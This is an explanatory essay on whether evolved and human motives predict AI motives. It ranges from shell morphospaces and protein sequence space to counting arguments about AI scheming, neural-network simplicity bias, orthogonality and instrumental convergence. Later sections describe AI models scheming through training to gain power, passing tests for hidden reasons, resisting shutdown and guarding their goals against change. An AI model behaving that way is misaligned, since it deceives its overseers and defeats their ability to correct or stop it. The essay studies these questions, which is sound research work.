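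Solé points out in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual* that if evolution could explore freely, actual shells should be spread fairly evenly through the cube. Instead they cluster in a few regions and leave most of it empty. In *The evolutionary biology of constraint*, Stephen Jay Gould describes a traditional explanation, that lineages could have reached any part of the cube but shapes in the empty parts would work badly. On that view, evolution has found most of what works, even though it has filled little of the space.

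There is good evidence for this explanation in particular groups. Raup noted that a shell with two valves can't have overlapping coils, because its hinge wouldn't work. McGhee (1980), in *Shell form in the biconvex articulate Brachiopoda*, measured 324 genera of brachiopods (two-valved sea animals) and attributed the small region they occupy to an optimal relation between area and volume. For snails, Noshita and colleagues (2012), in *Functional constraints on coiling geometry and aperture inclination in gastropods*, calculated the best compromise between a stable posture and an economical shell. Their result matched the range they estimated from 359 living species.

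Function doesn't explain everything, however. In *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*, Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002) followed all 588 named genera of ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, through 145 million years and three mass extinctions. Three basic shell shapes, all of which let the animal float at a constant depth, accounted for 84 per cent of the genera. But ancestry determined which traits were available, and one extinction wiped out a more diverse group than the one that survived. Saunders and colleagues regard chance as a pervasive influence and the hardest to assess.

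Extending one of the cube's axes, or plotting it on a logarithmic scale, would also change the fraction of the cube that is full, even if the shells stayed the same. Some real shells don't belong in the cube at all. The ammonite *Nipponites*, which appears in Texas Tech University's *The Bio-Geometry of Shells*, had a shell with no axis of coiling.

Roger Thomas and Wolf-Ernst Reif got a very different result for skeletons. They described skeletons by seven properties, each with two to four options: whether the skeleton is internal or external, whether it is rigid or flexible, whether its parts are rods, plates, cones or solids, how many parts there are, how they grow, whether they form in place, and how they fit together. This gives 1,536 combinations. The human finger is one of them, with several rigid, jointed, internal rods that grow in place by remodelling. Thomas and Reif concluded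 in *A design space for animal skeletons* (1992) that animals, living and extinct, had "very fully exploited" the possible designs.

Evolution also explored much of this space early. Thomas, Shearman and Stewart (2000), in *Evolutionary Exploitation of Design Options by the First Animals with Hard Skeletons*, classified the skeletal parts of 104 genera from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed just over 500 million years old. They counted which pairs of design options occurred together, such as internal with jointed. These animals used 146 of the 182 possible pairs, within about 15 million years of when the main animal groups with substantial hard parts appeared. All known animals together use 180.

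These are counts of pairs, though, not of whole designs. If every combination were possible, 16 well-chosen designs out of the 1,536 would include every pair. The categories are also broad, since a rib and a finger bone are both rods. The study is good evidence that animals have used nearly all the basic options for building a skeleton, but much weaker evidence that they have used most of the skeletons that would work.

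### Proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which living things normally use 20 types. A chain of 100 can therefore take 20^100 forms, or about 10^130. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) argued in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life on Earth?* that this number is misleading and that life may have explored all of the space that matters.

They first estimated how many sequences life could have produced. For an upper limit, they assumed that each of the Earth's 10^30 bacteria has 10^4 genes, that every gene is unique, and that each changes into a completely new one every year for four billion years. That gives 4 × 10^43 sequences. More cautious assumptions gave a lower limit of 4 × 10^21.

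Dryden and colleagues then reduced the size of the space. Most of the amino acids in a protein can change without much effect. In the most extreme simplification, only whether each one attracts or repels water matters, which leaves 2^100 possibilities for a chain of 100, or about 10^30. If only the surface of the protein counts, there are 2^33, or about 10^10. Many working units are also much shorter than 100 amino acids, and the upper limit on the number of sequences evolution has tried is enough to cover every chain of 33, even with all 20 types. Since proteins fold into only a few thousand basic shapes, they concluded that evolution could have found all of them, and that if life began again its proteins would be similar.

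Some of this overstates how much has been explored. They count chains of 100 amino acids drawn from three types as fully explored under the upper limit, but there are about 5 × 10^47 such chains, more than ten thousand times the limit. More seriously, they counted new sequences without considering how much these differed from the old ones. Evolution can produce many new sequences and still explore very little of the space if each one is close to an old one.

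In *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space*, Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026) measured how far proteins have spread through sequence space. They estimated the number of independent directions in which sequences vary within families of related proteins in vertebrates and bacteria. In theory, this number could be in the hundreds for a long protein, but it was about one in some families and above ten in only a few.

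To find out why, Isakova and colleagues simulated proteins evolving under different conditions. Strict selection could explain why a family varied in one dimension instead of two, but not why it varied in two instead of 200. Interactions between different parts of the protein made little difference to the total. The simulated proteins filled the space only when the researchers picked working sequences at random instead of having them all descend from one ancestor. They estimate that bacteria and similar single-celled organisms have covered about one part in 10^56 of the working sequences in a typical protein family over some four billion years. They expect the Sun to end life on Earth before evolution can cover the rest.

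That figure probably overstates how much of the space is unexplored. It is based on the assumption that working sequences are as common far from known proteins as they are nearby, which Isakova and colleagues say is clearly untrue. But the gap is so wide that even after a very large correction, most working sequences would remain untried.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Dryden and colleagues counted kinds of solution and Isakova and colleagues counted sequences that work. A huge number of sequences can fold into the same shape and do the same job, so evolution can find one that works while missing nearly all the others. TalkOrigins Archive's *Does evolution follow a path both straight and wide?*, by an author of the 2008 calculation, describes the available structures and functions as toolboxes that are small compared with the space of sequences.

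Isakova and colleagues nevertheless think that many useful functions remain undiscovered. The rarer a function is, the more likely evolution is to have missed it. In one experiment, about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 amino acids could bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, so life had ample opportunity to find that ability more than once. If only one chain in 10^100 can perform some other function, evolution would have needed a series of useful steps to reach it, and may never have done so. Nobody knows how many functions are that rare.

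By analogy, evolution has probably found the simple motives that work in a wide range of minds, such as a drive to seek fuel. It is much less safe to assume that evolution has found every elaborate motive that could work.

### Why evolution stays close to where it started

The biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a game in which a player turns WORD into GENE one letter at a time, and every step has to be an English word. WORD can become WORE, then GORE, GONE and GENE. Changing the O to an E works as the last step but not as the first, because WERD is not a word. Evolving lineages are under a similar rule, because each generation has to survive and reproduce. Evolution therefore normally can't reach an excellent design if every design one step away from it is useless.

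Old parts also become hard to replace once other things depend on them. Dennett uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example of how "mere historical happenstance" can restrict later options. Poon explains in *A Game of Cricket* that compatibility between the parts of the typing system mattered more than the efficiency of any one part. The layout survives because it is good enough, and according to American Scientist's *Keyboards, Codes and the Search for Optimality*, it has changed little since its inventors patented it in 1878, even though people now type on phones with their thumbs.

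The genetic code is a biological example of lock-in. Changing which amino acid a three-letter stretch of DNA stands for would alter thousands of proteins at once, and nearly all living things still use much the same code. Motives may become locked in too. Many biologists think that attachment between adult mammals reuses machinery that first attached mothers to their infants. If so, a mutation that removed one kind of attachment might damage the other, and a species could keep a motive long after it stopped being useful.

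An organism's development also makes some forms impossible. Dennett's green-striped giraffe is an example, because a real giraffe has to grow from a single cell, and genes can affect its appearance only by altering that growth. An essay at Serendip Studio contrasts this with fashion, where designers can bring back Victorian ruffles whenever they like. People who build machines have to work around old standards and habits, but they have more of the designer's freedom, so they may be able to reach regions that evolution could not.

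### If life began again

Gould thought that if the history of life started again, it would take a completely different course, and that humans were a very improbable accident. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagrees, citing the many cases in which separate lineages have evolved the same solution. He asks whether evolution has definite directions or is just one thing after another, and his book *Life's Solution* is subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

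Both can be partly right. Thomas and Reif suggest that chance and ancestry largely determine what happens to a single lineage, while geometry and the properties of materials determine which designs recur across many. On this view, a second history of life might produce jointed limbs but no humans. The philosopher Russell Powell takes a similar middle position on minds in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He argues that brains able to perceive a world of objects have evolved several times, but that the kind of culture that led to human technology may be a fluke.

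Motives don't fossilize, so testing this for them means comparing living animals. Vertebrates, insects and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) are a good choice because their last common ancestor was a simple worm-like creature. Animals in all three groups get hungry. A starved fruit fly, like a starved rat, searches harder for food and is less fussy about what it eats. Animals in all three groups also avoid injury and seek mates, and octopuses will investigate unfamiliar objects they can't eat.

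Competition for rank is less evenly spread across species. Paper wasps, hens and baboons all have hierarchies, while most octopuses live alone and have little use for one. Because the wasps rely on different hormones, they weaken Zador and LeCun's suggestion that dominance is a matter of testosterone. Octopuses are clever, so their mostly solitary lives are evidence against the idea that any sufficiently clever animal will want to be in charge.

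Care for others also varies between species. A female octopus guards her eggs, usually without eating, and dies around the time they hatch, so she never raises her young. Burying beetles do feed their larvae. Lasting attachments to particular individuals occur mostly in mammals and birds. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, mention evidence of empathy in elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago. Birds have versions of most of these social motives, so hardly any are unique to mammals. But caring what others say about you in your absence requires language, and as far as anyone knows only humans do it.

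Social motives seem more closely related to how animals live than to how intelligent they are. Animals that raise dependent young or live in stable groups tend to have them, whereas the octopus is intelligent and mostly lacks them. This is evidence against the view that kindness or a wish for status comes with intelligence. However, octopuses are only one lineage, and their short lives give them little time for relationships.

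The most widespread motives may also have evolved less independently than they appear to. The worm-like common ancestor of flies, octopuses and people already had to find food and avoid harm, so all three may have inherited the beginnings of hunger and fear from it. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but Shulman and Bostrom note that they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the same regulatory genes, that were present in the common ancestor.

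### A single origin, and the observers it produced

All known life descends from a common ancestor, so it counts as nearly one sample. Millions of species share the same basic chemistry, but they inherited it rather than evolving it separately. Similarly, surveying a large family about their surname would not show how common the name is in the country. Lineages become more independent as they diverge, and Isakova and colleagues think that many of the earliest protein families arose separately. Even so, no known life or mind came from a different starting point.

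The people studying this one sample are also part of it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possible universes. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1,000. In either universe, every civilisation that asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet. So the existence of human intelligence is not, on its face, evidence of which universe we are in.

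We also can't tell how hard each evolutionary step was from how long it took. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The three hardest locks normally take an average of one, ten and a hundred hours to pick. But the people who succeed will have spent about the same time on each of the three, roughly a quarter of an hour or a little more. Even a lock that normally took a million years would look no harder than the other hard locks.

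Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers of some relevant kind. Our existence then provides no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, but traits that observers don't need are still informative. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours. Finding bats on Earth would make the second possibility 100 times as probable as the first. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which is that one's own existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. This implies that intelligence is almost certainly not extremely rare, which some people consider too strong a conclusion to draw from merely existing.

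Shulman and Bostrom write about intelligence, but the same filter could apply to motives. Perhaps only curious and sociable animals can develop science. If so, everyone who does science will find curiosity and sociability in their ancestry, even if both are very rare among minds. Human curiosity would then be poor evidence that other minds are curious.

Octopuses are better evidence because they are not our ancestors, so our existence did not require them to be curious. Shulman and Bostrom use octopuses, crows and elephants to argue that complex learning and memory are not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. But they warn that the lucky step may have come earlier, because by their account nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, and octopuses inherited their neurons from the same ancestor as we did.

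## What a small sample does and does not show

All animal minds belong to one family tree, and human minds are a single twig of it. The sweeping argument against judging machines by ourselves starts from that fact. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible minds is Vast.
2. Evolved minds fill a small region of that space, and human minds are a dot within the region.
3. Artificial minds may come from elsewhere in the space.
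4. A small sample that nobody drew at random is a poor guide to the rest.

So human motivation is a poor guide to the motives of artificial minds.

The first two premises are roughly right, although there is no agreed way to measure the space, and evolution's coverage of it looks much better if we count kinds of solution instead of individual designs. The third premise is only that an artificial mind may come from anywhere in the space, which includes the region close to human minds, so it supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

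The premise about sampling is sound, but the size of the space of possible minds has little to do with it. A poll of 1,000 people chosen at random has a margin of error of about three percentage points in a city of a million, and about the same in a country of a billion. Human minds are not a random sample. Natural selection produced them from one starting point, so they would be poor evidence about minds in general even if the space were quite small. They are still good evidence about the part of the space they come from. How much human motives reveal about AI therefore depends on which part of the space AI developers draw from.

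### Yudkowsky's map

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in his June 2008 essay "The Design Space of Minds-in-General". People often asked him what AIs would be like, and he called this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans do form one, since they share a brain architecture. In his view, the term "AI" is so broad that it is like a word for "everything that isn't a duck".

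He asks readers to imagine a map on which all human beings fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, which might be far cleverer than ours but which we would still recognise as people. A larger region contains everything that a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the map is for minds in general, including AIs stranger than any of these.

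Yudkowsky argues that two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. People and petunias both depend on ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. It has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other parts of the cell rely on it. Two AIs need not have even that much in common.

In a comment on the essay, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but rejected the comparison. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life makes very different things out of the same blocks, as children do with Lego. English documents all contain the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu more alike than an English novel and a Russian one.

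One reader asked in reply why works from two cultures couldn't differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu. The answer was that they could, but usually don't. Another reader took Yudkowsky's real point to be that AI designers can start from scratch and escape evolution's lock-in, so AIs need not have any common core.

Goetz is right that a shared part is little evidence about the whole. A person and a petunia both have ATP synthase, and as far as anyone knows they have no motives in common. But his objection also weakens the case for expecting AIs to be alien, since two things can be alike without sharing parts. English and Russian novelists, for example, use different words to write about the same jealousies. The point about lock-in removes shared descent as a reason to expect similar motives, but it doesn't affect the other reasons.

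### What the count refutes

Yudkowsky next considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim that all of these minds have a property, or that none do, has that many chances to be false, so he thinks people should resist making either kind of claim about minds.

Sample size matters less here than it appears to. A claim that follows from what a mind is will be true of every mind, however many have been examined, just as every multiple of four is even. Claims about motives are vulnerable whatever the sample size, because a designer can often change what a system aims at and leave the rest alone. If a programmer reverses one sign in the part of a chess program that scores positions, the program will use the same skill to lose. That one program is enough to refute the claim that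 anything good at chess tries to win.

This is enough to reject several confident predictions. Yuval Noah Harari's rule that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate is a claim about all minds of a certain kind, and billions of years of evolution can't establish it. The claims that every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes kind and that no machine could ever want power fail for the same reason. But a prediction that most of the AIs built in the next decade will want power, or that the next one will be kind, isn't about all minds, so a count of possibilities neither supports nor refutes it.

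In 2008 Yudkowsky mostly kept to this limit, advising readers to ask what a particular mind would do because of how it is made. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces a bolder claim in Yudkowsky's later work. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would do nothing that people consider worthwhile. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers trained it. Gyges argues that this claim makes sense only if one imagines developers drawing a mind at random from an enormous space.

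That is probably unfair to the book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another hostile response, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares support their thesis with an analogy to evolution. This analogy is an argument about how training works, and it could succeed even if every argument from the size of the space failed.

### Volume and probability

The sweeping argument doesn't account for how new minds come about. Suppose humanlike minds occupy 10^-30 of the space, which is an invented figure. If the process that makes minds starts inside that region and rarely moves far, 99% of the minds it makes might stay there. A design inside the region would then be about 10^32 times as likely, on average, as a design outside it. Ratios of this size are quite ordinary. For example, it makes sense to look for lost keys in your flat first, even though the flat takes up less than 10^-30 of the volume of the Solar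 System out to Neptune's orbit.

Gyges compares the mistake to one that creationists make about evolution. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, but creationists calculate the odds of a working protein assembling itself by chance, and arrive at figures such as one in 10^77. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so getting from one to the other takes relatively few changes.

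Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had noticed the gap years earlier, in a LessWrong discussion opened by MinibearRex (2012). One suggested thinking about the AIs that some tens of thousands of researchers are likely to produce in the near future, a far smaller set than all possible AIs. Another, wedrifid, thought the odds of getting a machine that tortures simulated people were "almost entirely unrelated" to the share of possible AIs that would do so. Someone would have to build one on purpose, or through a small error while trying to build a friendly AI.

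The two chess programs differ by only one sign but have opposite goals, so a good starting point should not be too reassuring when a small error is possible. Developers who start near human minds may well produce something humanlike, but a near miss could still be a disaster. Human history also gives us reason not to assume that humanlike motives are safe.

### The dispute over counting schemers

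The fullest debate about volume and probability concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) examines an argument for expecting scheming that is based on counting goals. An AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins in a game that rewards gold coins. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness, because each would give it a reason to do well now and gain power later. On this argument, more of the goals that lead to high scores belong to schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

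Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts the last step. There seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so they need to be weighted somehow. Even with a finite number, the count may not matter much. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence about where he ate, since he may prefer Mexican food. Counting also leaves out how strongly a process selects. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories routinely produce working cars. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of training could halve the remaining options, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run might have a million steps.

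He gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a good reason why training would avoid them all. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for models that pursue goals and understand their own situation.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A network that fits its training examples could do almost anything on new ones, and very little of that would be correct. Far more possible networks memorise the examples than learn the general rule, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce memorisers.

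Networks trained on 992 examples of adding two whole numbers below 10,000 learned to answer new questions, even though the examples left almost all the answers open. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign answers to questions. The examples settle only 992 of the answers, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 ways to fill in the others. The share of these that gets even half of the remaining answers right is too small for standard software to calculate.

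Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" classifiers, which got nearly all their training examples right but did barely better than chance on new ones. Many were close, in the space of possible settings, to the network that ordinary training found instead, which was right 98.5 per cent of the time.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to possible outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The rule gives each face of a die a one in six chance if the outcomes are the six faces, but it implies that dice should often end up balanced on a corner if the outcomes are the angles at which a die could come to rest. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

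*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If one picks both ends of the chord at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
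- If one picks a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, it is 1/4.

Each answer is correct for one way of drawing chords, so the question has no single answer until somebody specifies the method. "A random mind" is no clearer than "a random chord", because picking at random among goals, programs or network settings could give very different results.

Some defenders of counting reply that the choice of method hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any method unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author answers that very few of the genomes that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up conditions in which selection reliably produces them. Training, too, puts a great deal of specific information into a network, since that is its purpose. It is still unclear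 whether this includes the right information about goals.

A stronger reply is that the parody compares scheming to memorising, which shows up as soon as somebody tests the network on new questions. A capable schemer would pass such tests, because it gives the right answers for reasons of its own. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay therefore argues that any goal is compatible with doing well in training. If so, the success of ordinary machine learning is weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest, since it mostly concerns faults that tests can reveal.

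A small sample is much better evidence when a difference in goals affects behaviour during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and the program learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds, the program learned to fetch it. A vast number of odd goals would have fitted those rounds equally well, but the program didn't acquire them.

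By the end of the exchange, both sides largely accept that possible goals need to be weighted, but they disagree about the weights. The participant who cites the coin game asks what counting the possible goals then adds. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

### Which rules neural networks learn

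Researchers have measured the weights in very simple cases. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks that sort strings of seven ones and zeros into two classes. There are 128 such strings and 2^128 ways to sort them, or about 3 × 10^38. Training on 64 of the strings still leaves 2^64 ways to sort the rest, or about 2 × 10^19. A learner that chose among these with equal probability would do no better than chance on the strings it hadn't seen. The networks did far better, as long as the correct rule was fairly simple.

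To find out why, Mingard and colleagues gave networks random settings 100 million times and recorded which rule each one followed. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones, because many more settings lead to them. Let K be a rule's complexity, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. The number of rules with complexity K grows as 2^K, while the probability that a random network follows any particular one of them falls roughly as 2^-K. The two effects cancel:

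2^K × 2^-K = 1.

Complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones, but the two groups are about equally likely overall. This balance is easy to upset. When the researchers drew the random settings from a wider range, the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. Networks trained from those settings made many more mistakes on simple problems.

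Counting can therefore work for neural networks if one counts settings instead of rules. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds networks that perform well on new examples mainly because they take up the most room among all the settings that fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report some support for this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where a poisoned image classifier occupied a smaller region of the space of settings than an unpoisoned one.

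They also estimated that choosing settings at random would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a small language model. The chance of finding some working language model is higher, because countless other networks would be just as good. Pythia's developers were able to produce this model with an ordinary training run despite those odds because training doesn't choose settings at random.

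Researchers still disagree about how much of neural networks' success comes from volume and how much from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use in training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with random choice among settings that fit the training data, using networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as they went from 30 training examples to 600. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) likewise attributes much of the success to volume, while noting that gradient descent has helpful biases of its own. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in one simplified kind of network, random choice fails when the network is very wide compared with its depth.

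None of these experiments measured how much capacity a given motive takes up, and a bias towards simple rules does not by itself favour either human or alien goals. What is simple for a network depends on what it has already learned. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, and that turning a concept the model already has into a goal would take very little extra capacity. If he is right, a network that has learned human concepts from human writing would save almost no capacity by adopting a simpler, stranger goal.

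### How much one lineage can tell us

A small calculation shows how far human evidence goes when the machine has no connection with people. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that a certain human motive is either general, meaning that most minds have it however they arose, or local to our lineage, and that the two are equally likely. If the motive is general, an independently designed mind has it with probability 0.9. If it is local, the probability is 0.1. Writing *g* for the probability that the motive is general, the prediction for the new mind is

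0.9*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*).

Humans have the motive under both possibilities, so finding it in ourselves doesn't help us choose between them. Both *g* and the prediction therefore stay at 0.5.

Finding the motive in a chimpanzee is almost no evidence that the motive is general. Chimpanzees are such close relatives of ours that a chimpanzee would very probably have the motive in either case, say with probability 0.99 if it is general and 0.97 if it is local. The finding raises *g* to only 0.505.

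A lineage that arose independently is far more informative, because it would have the motive with probability 0.9 if the motive is general and 0.1 if it is not. If we start with even odds that the motive is general, finding it in such a lineage raises the odds to nine to one.

| Evidence | Probability that the motive is general | Prediction for an independently designed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
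| Humans and chimpanzees have it | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Humans and one independent lineage have it | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Humans and two independent lineages have it | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Humans have it, one independent lineage lacks it | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The results depend on the starting odds. Someone who began with a 20 per cent chance that the motive is general would predict 0.26 from human evidence alone, and 0.65 after finding the motive in one independent lineage. Real lineages may also be only partly independent. The hunger of octopuses, for example, may go back to an ancestor they share with us, so they count for more than a chimpanzee but less than a fully independent lineage.

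In this example, someone who predicted that a machine would be kind, or would crave power, solely because people are like that has to go back to 0.5. The sweeping argument is right about this, for hopeful and fearful forecasts alike, but it gives nobody a reason to go below 0.5. A jury that learns a witness knows nothing about a case should likewise ignore the testimony, not conclude that the opposite is true. To show that artificial minds will be alien, one would have to argue both that most human motives are specific to our lineage and that nothing in how people make these machines passes those motives on. The size of the space of minds is not evidence for either claim.

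## Motives that any goal-seeking agent might share

Some human motives, such as the wish to stay alive, help with almost any goal. This is the shared-problem reason to expect them in a machine. In the terms of the calculation above, it is a reason to think these motives are general and not local to our lineage.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) begins by arguing that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. That skill would be as useful for counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as for curing malaria.

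Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks that even very odd goals are compatible with great intelligence, and uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be excellent at planning for what he cares about, for example by scheduling all his dental work on Tuesdays.

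The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. That was a reasonable guess about machines whose goals a programmer writes by hand, but it is much less obvious for machines that learn from human writing.

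### Would a superintelligence have to be moral?

The main philosophical challenge to orthogonality is the claim that a mind far more intelligent than ours would have to be good. Leonard Dung answers two versions of this claim in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine able to reason about everything could also reason about its own goals, and would see that filling the universe with paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that becoming responsive to evidence and becoming responsive to moral considerations may depend on each other, and points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, a system that learned to be very intelligent would tend to learn morality too.

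Dung replies that these arguments concern moral understanding, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns motives. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips, so its current goal would give it no reason to change. People do change their final goals, and Dung suggests that this may be because those goals are not basic, since nobody gives up wanting food or air. That seems too narrow a view of final goals, because people come to care about a child, a country or a god for its own sake, and none of these is a need like breathing. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may simply differ in this respect, which is a safer claim.

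Olle Häggström set out the second version, which assumes that there are objective moral truths, that it is possible to know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. The last premise is called moral internalism. The argument concludes that a superintelligence would know the moral truths and therefore be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung notes that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second, so the combination is rarer than those figures suggest.

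Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to take it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor's statements don't express genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement would motivate. They would have to say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. The machine would be no less dangerous for never having sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

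This reply rebuts the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. Railton's suggestion is harder to dismiss because it is an empirical claim about what tends to happen during learning. As evidence against it, Dung notes that developers can train capable game-playing systems on almost any score, including ones that led a system to move in circles collecting points. He leaves open whether the same holds for a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

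The distinction between understanding and motive also limits what a conversation can prove about a model. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence against the fear that a superintelligence would follow instructions so literally that it caused disaster. The model's answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it had a laboratory and could carry the plan out.

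### What almost any goal requires

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that much of a machine's behaviour would be predictable even if its final goals could be almost anything. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals from being altered and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the argument for self-protection into the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off.

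Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these things is much like Omohundro's, but has better technology as a separate item. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble with their other plans, not because they have a drive to do it. A machine might likewise try to survive only because survival helps it achieve its other goals.

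Together, the two theses imply that some human motives may recur in a machine because they are useful, while others need not.

| Human motive | What a machine with goals might share | What it need not share |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | Avoiding shutdown while there is work to do | Dread, or a wish to live for its own sake |
| Hunger | Securing electricity and computing power | Pleasure in eating |
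| Curiosity | Seeking information that could change a decision | Interest in facts of no use to it |
| Wish for status | Protecting a reputation that makes others cooperate | Enjoying admiration |

Most of these motives contain both parts, which is one reason arguments about whether AI will be "like us" are hard to settle. Someone who predicts that a machine will guard its reputation and someone who denies that it will be vain may both be right.

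Human beings are also a poor guide to some of the motives on Bostrom's list. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. But people often let their values drift, and sometimes change them on purpose. A person who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it. If we judge by ourselves, we might underestimate how firmly a machine would protect its goals.

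Not every item is useful to every agent. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom accepts that an agent that has reliable expert advice, or that needs a lot of resources to think, might also have little use for more intelligence.

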